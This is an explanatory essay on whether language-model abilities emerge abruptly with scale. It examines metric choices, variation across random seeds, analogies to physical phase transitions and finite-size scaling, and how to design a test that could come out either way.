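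On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a set of exam questions, a similar Chinese set called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the average probability on the correct option and the Brier score. The probability showed the same tipping point as accuracy. The Brier score gave a less clear result because it was already improving before the loss reached 2.2. They argue that this early improvement was not learning. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options, so it also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong ones. The table shows two guessers that don't know any of the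 answers to four-option questions.

| Guesser | Accuracy | Average probability on right option | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the first option every time | 25% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Equal probability on every option | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A model that moved from the first row to the second would halve its Brier score without learning any answers. The models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

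This may explain why the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers by Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores were also divided by the number of options. In that case, guessing would score 0.25 on a question with two options and 0.16 on one with five, and by their reading only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smaller models would then have improved steadily with size mostly by becoming less overconfident, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities.

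The argument depends on a guess about how someone else calculated a score, and the baseline it uses does not cleanly separate models that beat chance from those that don't. A model that picks the right one of two options 60 percent of the time, always with 95 percent confidence, beats chance but would score 0.36, worse than a pure guesser. The average probability assigned to the right option ranks the two correctly, giving that model 0.59 and a guesser 0.50. The result for this metric is therefore the better evidence that the tipping point on MMLU and C-Eval is real.

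A tipping point need not be a jump, though. Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually beyond the threshold, and their definition of an emergent ability (absent at higher loss, present at lower loss) sets no minimum steepness. Under the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for parameters, doubling the size of a model with a loss of 2.2 would lower its loss to about 2.09. A 30-point jump in accuracy within one doubling would therefore have to occur over that small fall in loss. The curves more clearly show a bend that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the flat part, which is the kind of jump Wei defended.

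There are other reasons for caution. The threshold rests on three training runs, one at each size. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens, but their scores stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. The researchers scored the two sets of word problems only by exact match. The figure of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers can't use it. Published results for the LLaMA models also include an exception to the rule that equal loss means equal performance. Early in training, the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss, possibly because its developers had smoothed their curves.

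Scores on RACE, a reading test with similar prompts, improved from the start, which suggests that the jumps on other tests did not happen just because the models learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues attribute the earlier improvement on RACE to its questions being easier, since the answers are in a passage supplied with them.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

With only one training run per model size, we can't tell whether a different random seed would have moved the tipping point. Training can be extremely sensitive to the starting weights. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could affect the outcome as much as redrawing all the weights.

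Zhao and colleagues, whose counting experiment appeared at the start, dealt with this by training small models with many random seeds, 250 at each size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, a model received two numbers and had to list every number from the first to the second. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. In the addition task, the model trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, it wrote the answer backwards and received hints marking each digit's position. The researchers varied model size by adding layers or by making each layer wider.

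At many sizes, the exact-match scores on the longer problems formed two clusters, one of runs that largely failed and one of runs that largely succeeded. This explains why the score for seed 93 jumped while the score for seed 205 rose in a nearly straight line. A larger model needs a different set of starting weights, so models of different sizes are unrelated even when they share a seed number. The "curve" for one seed is therefore a series of unrelated runs. It jumps where one run comes from the failing cluster and the next from the successful one, and it looks smooth where neighbouring runs come from the same cluster.

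### Are the clusters an effect of the metric?

Exact match could have produced the clusters by itself. To check, Zhao and colleagues built a continuous counterpart. For each test problem, they looked up the loss on every token of the correct answer, giving the model the correct tokens up to that point, and kept only the largest loss. The error score is the average of these largest losses over all problems:

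error = average over problems of (largest loss on any token of the correct answer)

They used the largest loss because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong but barely raises the average loss. In a 40-digit answer, a single digit with a loss of 4 adds only 0.1 to the average. The largest loss is closely related to exact match. If it is below 0.69, the model gives every correct token a probability above one half, so always picking the most likely token produces the right answer. But the largest loss has no cutoff, so a slight change in the model's probabilities can change it only slightly.

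The addition runs still formed two clusters on this score, and also on a second continuous metric based on the lowest probability given to any correct token.

Continuous metrics can exaggerate clusters too. Suppose runs are spread evenly from −6 to 6 in their log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the right token divided by the probability of a wrong one. A plot of probabilities would still show two clusters, because nearly a third of the runs would give the right token a probability below 10 percent and nearly a third above 90 percent. On a plot of losses, the successful runs would bunch together near zero, but the failed ones would be spread out between 0.7 and 6. Loss is therefore a harder test than probability of whether the failed runs form a cluster. For addition, they formed a fairly convincing cluster even in the loss. For counting, they were more diffuse, and even where they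 were most distinct they formed only a wide hump on a long tail.

For two other experiments, described below, the researchers supplemented the plots with Hartigan's dip test. The test uses the runs' cumulative curve, which shows the share of runs at or below each score. If the runs form a single cluster, the curve gets steeper up to the cluster's peak and flatter after it. If they form two clusters, the curve is steep, then flat, then steep again, which no single-peaked distribution can match. The dip is the largest gap between the runs' curve and the closest single-peaked distribution's curve. Researchers then calculate how often runs from a single-peaked distribution would produce a dip at least that large.

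The dip reaches its maximum of 25 percentage points when there are two tight clusters of equal size. If only one run in ten succeeds, the dip is about 5 points, which could occur by chance in a sample of 80. So the test can easily miss a small successful cluster. A significant result shows that there is more than one cluster, but not how far apart they are or whether one consists of successes.

### How single runs jump while the average climbs

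The hypothetical model family below shows how clustered scores can produce jumps without any sudden change in the average. Every run either learns a general method of addition and scores 80, or doesn't and scores 0. Larger models learn the method more often.

| Relative size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 20 | 0 |
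| 8 | 40% | 32 | 0 |
| 16 | 60% | 48 | 80 |
| 32 | 80% | 64 | 80 |

A researcher who trains one model of each size sees only one run from each row. The smallest model always fails, so the plot will contain an 80-point rise between neighbouring sizes unless all the others fail too. The chance of such a rise is 97 percent, although the average score never rises by more than 16 points from one size to the next. The rise might come at any size from 2 to 32. In nearly half of all such plots, the score also falls back to 0 at some larger size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same process explains some of the erratic scaling curves in BIG-bench.

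Their own results had this pattern. In the addition task, the most common score rose abruptly at a certain size, while the average rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored above 20 percent and the average score of those runs also generally rose gradually, including at the sizes where the most common score jumped.

Whether this family scales smoothly depends on which score is meant. The expected score, which is the average over seeds used in the last section, contains no 30-point jump within one doubling, but the scores of models that somebody has actually trained almost always contain one. A developer who can afford only one large model gets the result of a single seed, so the 80-point difference is real for that developer. Averages over many seeds describe the training method better than any one model.

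As four-layer models in the counting task got wider, their average score fell before rising again. Among runs that scored above 50 percent, performance improved steadily with width. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. This is another case in which expected performance gets worse with scale, so an upper limit on jumps that assumes it never does would be invalid here.

### Why the second cluster appears suddenly

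The table's second cluster appears at relative size 2, three doublings before most runs succeed. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in the addition task. In the smallest models, no run could handle the longer numbers. Once the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs did very well. These successful runs were far from the failures as soon as they appeared, with no middle group that improved gradually before splitting off.

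The researchers calculated how far the scores at each size would have to move to match the scores at the largest size (the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions). The distance fell sharply at three layers and at two heads, but changed only gradually at the larger sizes where success became the most common outcome.

They attribute the sudden appearance to a minimum capacity. In their counting experiment, one-layer models of every width scored almost perfectly on sequences as long as those in training, but none could count further. A general method seems to need more than one layer, and below that minimum no choice of seed helps. Just above it, the method is possible but hard to learn, so only a few runs succeed. These runs score highly at once because a method that works for every digit also works for longer numbers, while a partial method scores poorly under exact match. Larger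 models succeed in more runs. A researcher with one run per size would probably see only failures just above the minimum, and would therefore overestimate it.

Even a large sample can't establish that success is impossible below the minimum. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. The second cluster would then appear because a small probability rose steeply, rather than because success went from impossible to possible.

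The share of successful addition runs did not follow the gradual trend between two and three layers. If the increase was large enough, the expected score also jumped there. This is the study's best candidate for a jump that would remain after averaging over seeds, although an extra layer is a large addition to such a small model.

### Tests closer to real language models

Because training a large language model 200 times would be too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took two finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 restarts for each mixture, though their appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

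When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. At 10 percent, they split into a cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above. Once the share exceeded 20 percent, all 80 scored around or above 25 percent. The larger model consistently scored in that range already with the 10 percent mixture.

The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The dip test gave a p-value below 0.001 for the 0.5-billion-parameter models at 10 percent. Loss also revealed further clusters among low-scoring models that accuracy had grouped together. On ordinary text, however, the losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, so the clustering was not just a general effect of restarting the models.

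The two clusters differ in a fairly basic ability, which is giving a valid answer. Guessing on MMLU gives 25 percent, so a model that scores near zero isn't producing valid answers. The successful cluster had learned the format, and the runs well above 25 percent had also recovered some knowledge. The models in Du and colleagues' experiments started at 25 percent and rose above it. The two MMLU results therefore concern different changes, and neither replicates the other.

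For grammar, Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. English speakers turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into "Can the dog that can't swim run?" A model that moved the first auxiliary verb to the front would instead produce "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The question examples in the training data fit both rules. Other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other, and the researchers varied the proportions. The test used only sentences for which the two rules give different questions, so a model that follows the English rule scores 100 percent and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0.

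With a mixture that strongly favoured the English rule, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70 percent. Six-layer models split, with most scoring 100 percent and some 0. The split persisted on a continuous metric and was significant under the dip test. Averaging could hide such a change completely. If 70 percent of the six-layer models scored 100 percent and the rest 0, their average would be 70 percent, the same as for the three-layer models.

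The mean score in this experiment also rose abruptly, from near 0 to about 80, when the sentences favouring the English rule reached 10 percent. But the experiment varied the composition of the training data rather than scale. The failing runs did not lack an ability either, since they had learned a different rule and applied it consistently.

### What each side can claim

Defenders of emergence can point out that the difference between success and failure remains under continuous metrics. In these tasks, a model tends either to have the skill or to lack it, and nobody can predict which a given run will produce. The results also support the idea that some skills require a minimum capacity.

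The most useful finding for the smooth view is that the probability of success often changes gradually with model size. A published jump at a very large size might then mean only that success became likely there, having already been possible in much smaller models. Someone could predict the average of many runs well even if every individual plot looks abrupt.

Both sides also have to revise their claims. Some jumps remain after rescoring, contrary to what some readers of the 2023 paper expected. The size at which a single published model first succeeds is a poor guide to how large a model must be to have the ability.

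Zhao and colleagues overstate the case against the metric explanation when they write that some breakthroughs remain emergent, "8% of high-breakthroughness datasets in BIG-Bench", and cite Schaeffer and colleagues for the figure. That paper counted the metrics used in reported cases of emergence, and the 8 percent appears to be the cases that used neither of the two most common metrics. The count does not show that those cases survived rescoring, so the figure does not measure the share of jumps that are real.

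A jump that survives a continuous metric may still not reflect a sudden change inside the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all. They leave open which of the rest correspond to real changes in mechanism. Their main caution comes from small models trained on modular arithmetic. Such a model can memorise its training examples early and begin to solve new ones only much later, quite suddenly. Researchers who examined the internals found that the general method had been forming gradually in the meantime.

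### Other studies with repeated runs

The closest independent follow-up is the ten-seed Pythia study by Baherwani and colleagues. Their models were fully trained on ordinary text, unlike the restarted Qwen models. Besides the repeated sequence described earlier, the researchers tested three tasks, including one that requires identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. As in the smaller experiments, success depended on the seed, and larger models succeeded more often and earlier. On these tasks too, the probability of the correct token rose sharply within individual runs.

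A run counted as successful if the correct token was the model's most likely continuation of a single prompt. Some seeds succeeded and others didn't, but a pass/fail criterion can split runs this way even if the underlying probabilities vary continuously. Ten seeds are too few to show whether the final probabilities form two clusters.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest a possible reason why the probability of success rises gradually. They trained small models on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped each time a model learned which inputs mattered for one output. When they guided the model's attention towards the right inputs, the plateaus disappeared and it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Adding attention heads also helped. They hypothesise that each head searches separately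 for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one.

Suppose each head has an independent 5 percent chance of learning the pattern before training ends, and a model needs only one head to learn it. A model with 8 heads would succeed 34 percent of the time, one with 16 heads 56 percent, one with 32 heads 81 percent and one with 64 heads 96 percent. Whatever the chance per head, doubling the number of heads would raise the success rate by at most 25 percentage points. Each run would still either learn the pattern or miss it, so a gradual trend in the average can come from all-or-nothing events.

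*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion about models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each. The team had trained 45 of the 50 models themselves to study how stable training is. On standard benchmarks, accuracy was largely consistent across seeds and improved predictably with size. Only two runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were of models with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in the loss during training.

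This is evidence against large random jumps in broad benchmark scores, but the outlier rule would not have detected an even split. If five runs score 80 and five score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 40, so no run lies more than one standard deviation from the average. The narrow spread of the accuracy scores is better evidence, since two distant clusters would have widened it. Four of the benchmarks could not have shown a breakthrough, because every model performed no better than guessing on them.

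Consistency is also weaker on single questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when all answers match. On two benchmarks, kappa settled at about 0.5. Models with nearly equal accuracy therefore disagreed on many answers, and random differences in what each had learned may largely have cancelled out in the average. That would explain why benchmark scores were stable even though Baherwani and colleagues got varied results from single prompts.

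Seeds may also matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged. Larger models later grew more alike again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement came sooner and more reliably for common words than for rare ones. Nobody has shown that abilities follow the same pattern, but if they do, random differences in large models would show up mainly in rarely needed skills, where a general benchmark is least likely to detect them.

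These studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Naomi Saphra co-authored the experiments with hundreds of seeds, the PolyPythias study, the survey, and both studies of breakthroughs within training runs described two sections ago. The studies by Du and colleagues and by Baherwani and colleagues come from separate groups, so they are more valuable as confirmation than another study by the same researchers would be.

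The main limitation of this evidence is model size. The models trained with hundreds of seeds were tiny and learned artificial tasks. The restarted Qwen models kept most of their original weights, so they probably varied differently from models trained from scratch, and two sizes are too few to show the shape of a trend. The largest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention consists of ten models, trained by another team in 2024. Each has 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as the largest GPT-3 model, and ten runs could easily miss a cluster that contains one run in ten. No comparable study exists for the largest current models, so it is unknown whether their abilities split into clusters across seeds.

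## How do physicists tell a phase transition from a smooth change, and does the method carry over?

Some researchers now take Wei and colleagues' comparison between emergent abilities and phase transitions literally. Physicists are familiar with the difficulty that scaling curves present, because they can only simulate finite systems, where a true break and a steep slope look alike. They therefore measure the change in systems of several sizes and see whether it gets sharper as the systems grow.

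### Why a finite system has no true break

At temperature T, the probability of each possible arrangement of a system's parts is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the arrangement and k is a constant. Adding up these terms gives the partition function:

Z(T) = sum over all arrangements of exp(−E/kT)

Average properties of the system, such as its energy, can be calculated from the logarithm of Z and its derivatives. If the number of arrangements is finite, Z is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so its logarithm and the averages are also smooth at every temperature above absolute zero.

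This argument fails for a system with infinitely many parts, where a curve that gets steeper as the system grows can become discontinuous. *Lattice QCD* (2014) notes that phase transitions generally appear only in infinite volume. A litre of water has about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, enough that its difference from an infinite system is too small to notice.

Two invented systems illustrate how size can help tell a phase transition from a smooth change. Each has V units that are either on or off. The order parameter m is the average share of units that are on, and the control variable t is the temperature, measured from the midpoint of the change. In the united system, all the units switch together, and m = 1/(1 + exp(−Vt)). In the patchy system, they switch in independent patches of 100, and m = 1/(1 + exp(−100t)) at every size. The susceptibility is the slope of m, or how strongly m responds to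 a small change in t. The width is the range of t over which m climbs from 10 to 90 percent.

| Units | United: peak susceptibility | United: width | Patchy: peak susceptibility | Patchy: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.044 | 25 | 0.044 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.022 | 25 | 0.044 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.011 | 25 | 0.044 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.0055 | 25 | 0.044 |

With 100 units, the two systems are identical, so no measurement could tell them apart. With 800, the united system's peak is eight times as high and an eighth as wide, while the patchy system's curve hasn't changed. As it grows, the united system approaches a true phase transition, whereas the patchy one has a crossover, which may be rapid but stays smooth at any size.

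In both systems, the susceptibility also equals V times the variance, over many observations at the same t, of the share of units that are on. Physicists can therefore measure it from random fluctuations in that share.

### The scaling formula

Finite-size scaling makes this comparison precise. *Phase diagram of QCD in strong background magnetic field* (2022) uses the formula

χ(L, T) = L^(γ/ν) × φ((T − T_c) × L^(1/ν))

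where χ is the susceptibility, L is the length of the system's side, T is the temperature, and T_c is the temperature at which the infinite system has its transition. The critical exponents γ and ν are numbers that depend on the kind of transition. The function φ has the same shape for every size.

In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In three dimensions, γ is then 1 and ν is 1/3, so both powers of L become L³, the volume. The peak therefore grows in proportion to the volume and narrows at the same rate. The united system follows this rule exactly.

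In a second-order transition, such as a heated magnet losing its magnetism, the order parameter varies continuously, but its slope changes abruptly. The peak still grows without limit as the volume increases, but more slowly than the volume. In a crossover, the peak's height and width settle at constant values, as *Recent Result in QCD Thermodynamics from the Lattice* (2007) explains.

To apply the formula, physicists measure χ over a range of temperatures for several system sizes. They divide each χ by L^(γ/ν) and plot the result against (T − T_c) × L^(1/ν). If they have the right exponents, the curves for all the sizes coincide.

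The method can miss a transition if the measurements are poor. According to *Phase transitions in quantum chromodynamics*, simulations that never flip between the two phases are useless for this test, and a first-order transition is easy to overlook when one phase seems permanently stable.

### How physicists established that a transition was absent

Protons and neutrons are made of quarks held together by gluons. At about two trillion degrees, protons and neutrons dissolve into a plasma of quarks and gluons. The early universe cooled through this temperature. If it had gone through a strong first-order transition as it did so, bubbles would have formed, and their collisions could have produced gravitational waves.

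Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2006), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, simulated the change on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space and time. They used twelve lattices for the hot system, ranging from 12 points along each side in space and 4 in time to 48 in space and 10 in time. On each one they measured the chiral susceptibility, which is the system's response to a change in the mass of the lightest quarks. This response peaks near the transition temperature.

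At the coarsest spacing, the largest volume was eight times the smallest. The peak didn't grow with volume, whereas a first-order transition would have made it eight times as high and a second-order one would have raised it by somewhat less.

Coarse lattices can give misleading results, so the researchers used four spacings to estimate the peak on an infinitely fine lattice. They did this for three volumes, the largest about five times the smallest. In a true transition, the peak grows without limit as the volume increases, so the inverse of its height should approach zero. Instead, the inverse approached 22 (in the units they used), with an uncertainty of 2. If the transition were first-order, the probability of such a poor fit by chance would be about 10⁻¹⁹, and if it were second-order, 7 × 10⁻¹³. Aoki and colleagues concluded that the change was a crossover.

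This is much better evidence of absence than a failure to find a jump in a scaling plot, because the theory specified how much the peak should grow and its height stayed constant. The method could also have given the opposite answer. *Lattice QCD* reports that the peak grew in proportion to the volume in a simpler theory with gluons but no quarks. Physicists have also found a peak that grows with system size in quark matter under an extremely strong magnetic field.

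Even so, the result can't rule out transitions of every size. Suppose the peak has a constant part and a part that grows in proportion to volume, and the growing part is 1 percent of the total in the smallest system. A fivefold increase in volume would raise the peak by 4 percent, which would be hard to detect when the final estimate is uncertain by about 10 percent.

Earlier simulations often used unrealistically heavy quarks to save computation, which made them unreliable because the kind of transition depends on the quark masses. In a version of the theory with three equal quarks, the transition is first-order when the quarks have no mass, probably a crossover at intermediate masses, and first-order again when they are infinitely heavy. The method used to put the theory on a coarse grid could even reverse the result. Similar reversals could mislead someone who infers how large language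 models behave from small ones.

The crossover that Aoki and colleagues describe is a rapid change, and an equally rapid rise in capability would be a jump even if the curve stayed smooth in an infinitely large network. Ruling out a phase transition therefore doesn't show that capability scales smoothly in the sense that matters most to people who worry about sudden new abilities.

### What would count as size in a neural network?

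The scaling formula needs two quantities that physicists can vary independently. They fix the size of the system, sweep the temperature, and repeat the sweep at another size. AI researchers usually plot capability against only one quantity, the scale of the model. If scale is the control variable, there is no second curve from a larger system to compare, so nobody can check whether the rise gets sharper in larger systems.

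Using the number of parameters N for both roles would make the formula empty. It would read

χ(N) = N^a × φ((N − N_c) × N^b)

where N_c is the supposed threshold and a and b are positive exponents. Above the threshold, each N gives a different value inside φ. Whatever the data look like, someone could choose a φ that fits them perfectly.

A more promising choice is to treat parameter count as system size, training time as the control variable, and the probability of the correct answer as the order parameter. Variation between seeds could serve as the fluctuations. But larger models often learn faster, which can look like a transition that sharpens with size. Suppose a small model's score climbs between steps 40,000 and 60,000, and a model twice as large makes the same climb between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The larger model's climb takes half as many steps, as it would in a first-order transition.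 But in both models the climb ends at 1.5 times the step where it began, so the larger model may simply be learning everything twice as fast. A fair comparison would have to correct for this difference in learning speed.

Another, deeper problem with the analogy is that adding parameters to a network may change how it works, whereas adding water just gives more of the same substance, with molecules that interact the same way in a bucket as in a cup. A network can grow through wider layers, more layers or more attention heads, and these needn't lead to the same limit. Researchers therefore have to say which parts of the network they are multiplying and why the result is a larger version of the same system.

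### Claims of phase transitions in language models

Several recent preprints claim to have found phase transitions in language models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports one during the training of a tiny model. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) reports one at about 7 billion parameters. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) describes legal reasoning as "crystallizing" between 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Latent Object Permanence* (Alpay and Kilictas, 2026) places a transition about two-fifths of the way through a model's layers.

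| Preprint | Models compared | Control variable | Proposed order parameter | Finite-size scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Hong | one, 3.6 million parameters | training time | statistics of generated words | proposed as future work |
| Sun and Haghighat | six, 0.5 to 32 billion | randomness of output; parameters | "energy" of generated text | neither done nor proposed |
| Anderson | two, 8 and 70 billion | parameters | dimension of internal states | neither done nor proposed |
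| Alpay and Kilictas | several, 1.5 to 30 billion | depth within the model | concentration of internal activity | formula proposed, not fitted |

Hong and Hong trained their model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of the real words it produced rose from about 1.5 towards 2.5 characters, and several other measures changed at about the same time, while the loss curves stayed smooth. Hong and Hong argue that so many simultaneous changes can't be an effect of the metric.

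But some of these measures have to change together. One is the variance of the number of correct words in each 21-word stretch, divided by the mean of that number. If every word is independently correct with probability p, this ratio is 1 − p, and the same ratio for incorrect words is p. As the model improves, the first ratio falls from 1 towards 0 and the second rises from 0 towards 1. Hong and Hong treat this kind of swap as the defining sign of the transition, yet it would happen however gradually p rose. The arithmetic doesn't explain the brief reversals they saw around the same steps. But they studied only one size of model, so they can't show that any of the changes would sharpen in a larger system.

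Sun and Haghighat had data better suited to a finite-size test. They used six models from the Qwen2.5 family and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At a temperature of about 1.2, every model's output changed from meaningful text to nonsense. They measured an "energy" based on how strongly the tokens in the text relate to one another, by analogy with the O(N) model in physics, which describes interacting spins on a lattice.

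In Sun and Haghighat's analogy, each token corresponds to one site on the lattice, so the natural measure of system size is the length of the text, not the number of parameters. If the change at 1.2 is a true transition, it should become sharper in texts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but they only used texts of 1,024 tokens.

Their claim about 7 billion parameters concerns higher temperatures, where the energy fell again in models with up to 3 billion parameters but stayed high in those with 7 billion or more. They interpret this as larger models recognising their own output as nonsense. But Alibaba's specifications for Qwen2.5 show that the three smaller models use the same table of token vectors for input and output, while the larger ones use separate tables. Because the energy comes from products of token vectors, this design difference might explain some or all of the apparent threshold.

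Sun and Haghighat also regard scaling laws as nearly synonymous with phase transitions. But the power laws of a phase transition describe behavior near a critical point, and the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted has no critical size. A power law can also have other causes, such as skills that differ widely in how often they are needed in text.

Anderson's comparison is the easiest to assess because it has only two model sizes. He counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in the models' internal states. For legal questions, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It stayed at 501 for mathematics and barely changed for science. He acknowledges that these data cannot distinguish a sharp transition from smooth compression, and proposes testing intermediate and larger sizes. That would help locate a steep rise or fall, but it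 isn't finite-size scaling, because the number of parameters would still be the only quantity that varied.

The measure is also open to question. According to the methods section, Anderson calculated it from each model's state at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning had begun. Its value is exactly 501 for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both models, which is suspicious and might reflect a limit in the analysis.

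Alpay and Kilictas come closest to the physicists' method because they write a scaling formula with separate roles for size (parameters) and the control variable (the fraction of layers already passed). But they present it as a hypothesis and fit no exponents. They locate the transition where their order parameter changes most between neighbouring layers, but even a gradual change has a largest step. The order parameter rose from about 0.69 to 0.90 in the 30-billion-parameter model and from 0.63 to 0.81 in an 11-billion-parameter model. The models come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference.

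### Can changes inside a model serve as an order parameter?

Researchers who understand how a network performs a task can measure the mechanism directly and use that measurement, instead of a test score, as the order parameter. This avoids some of the arguments about scoring.

Induction heads are one candidate for a phase transition. An induction head is a part of the attention system that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model repeat what came next. After "A B C A B", it favours C. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Olsson and colleagues (2022) in which these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The change looks abrupt on a plot of a long training run, but the amount of training text doubled while it took place.

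Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is good evidence that the mechanism produces the ability, but showing that the change is a phase transition would require evidence that it sharpens with system size.

In other cases, an internal measure changes gradually while behaviour changes abruptly. The computer scientist Boaz Barak discusses two examples in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. One is grokking, the sudden late success of the modular-arithmetic models mentioned in the last section. Nanda and colleagues derived progress measures that track how well these models have learned the general method before their test performance improves.

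The other example comes from Barak's own work with colleagues on parities, the kind of odd-or-even task on bits that Michaud and colleagues also used. The error fell abruptly during training, but the weights on the relevant bits grew more gradually. The loss also fell abruptly, so a pass/fail metric can't explain the jump.

A network whose weights change gradually can make considerable progress before much of it shows in its output. Suppose, as a simplification, that the answer depends on three bits and the strength of the network's signal is the product of three equal weights. As each weight grows from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8, the signal grows from 0.008 to 0.064 to 0.512.

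Such results show that behaviour can change abruptly while some internal quantities change more gradually. They may also make a jump predictable, but they don't rule out a phase transition. A pan of water warms steadily until it boils, and boiling is still a phase transition, with temperature as the control variable and density as the order parameter. A gradually growing weight might correspond to temperature, and the network's behaviour to density. To test for a transition, researchers would have to measure how sharply behaviour responds to the weight in networks of different sizes.

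Progress measures also benefit from hindsight, because a researcher who knows how the finished network solves a task can search its earlier versions for signs of that solution. Among hundreds of internal quantities, some will rise before the behaviour changes even if they are unrelated to it. Barak points out that many realistic tasks require several steps to go right, and that nobody may know how to divide such a task into predictable parts until a model has solved it.

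A more general measure would not require knowing the solution. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which describes how much room a network's current parameters have to change while barely affecting the loss. Researchers can estimate it without choosing a particular skill, and its trend has changed at the same points in training as known changes inside the model. But Barez and colleagues report that researchers have matched these points to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used the measure to predict a transition.

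## What would a test that could come out either way look like?

Researchers could test whether a particular ability jumps within a particular range of model sizes. Before seeing any scores, they would have to decide which results would count as a jump, which would count against one, and which would be inconclusive. A hypothetical experiment with small models shows what those decisions involve.

### What to fix before training

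Suppose the ability is carrying in three-digit addition. The researchers set aside 10,000 sums that require a carry and keep them out of the training text. They fix the prompt, because adding a worked example can change the score. For each sum, they record the probability the model gives to the correct digit in each column that receives a carry. The score is the average of these probabilities, times 100, so a model that guesses evenly among the ten digits scores 10.

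This score gives graded credit, so it can't create a jump the way exact match can. It also leaves out digits that a model could get right without carrying, because counting them would dilute a jump. The researchers have to choose the score in advance because someone who tries enough metrics can usually find one that makes a curve look steep or gentle.

Next they choose the smallest jump that matters, here a rise of 30 points within a 1.93-fold increase in parameters. These numbers depend on the purpose of the test and can't be derived from a statistical formula. For instance, a developer that checks for a dangerous skill each time its models roughly double in size needs to know how much the skill could grow between checks.

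The researchers train models with 10, 19, 37, 72, 139, 268, 518 and 1,000 million parameters, each about 1.93 times as large as the last. They enlarge the models by widening the layers and keep the number of layers fixed, because one more layer would be a big change to a small model. They increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters. Enlarging the models another way might give a different result, so the result applies only to this method.

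### Seeds and decision rules

Zhao and colleagues found that training runs of the same design can split into failures and successes. If one run in twenty succeeds at some size, twenty seeds will all fail 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), and the researchers may conclude that models of that size can't learn to carry. Sixty seeds will all fail about 5 percent of the time. Testing sixty seeds at each of eight sizes requires 480 training runs.

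Extra questions can't replace extra seeds. With 10,000 questions, the researchers can measure how well one trained model carries, with a standard error of half a percentage point, but they still don't know how a model trained with another seed would have done.

They then compare average scores across sizes, with 30 points as the margin for an equivalence test:

- The ability jumps if the average rises by significantly more than 30 points between two neighbouring sizes.
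- It does not jump by that much if the rise across every two consecutive gaps is significantly less than 30 points.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

The second rule covers two gaps at a time because a 1.93-fold range can begin in one gap and end in the next. It also assumes that expected performance never falls between tested sizes.

Testing seven gaps gives seven chances of a false alarm, so a rise counts as a jump only if it exceeds 30 points by at least 2.45 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.645. The no-jump verdict needs no such correction because all six two-gap comparisons must pass, so adding comparisons makes a false no-jump verdict less likely.

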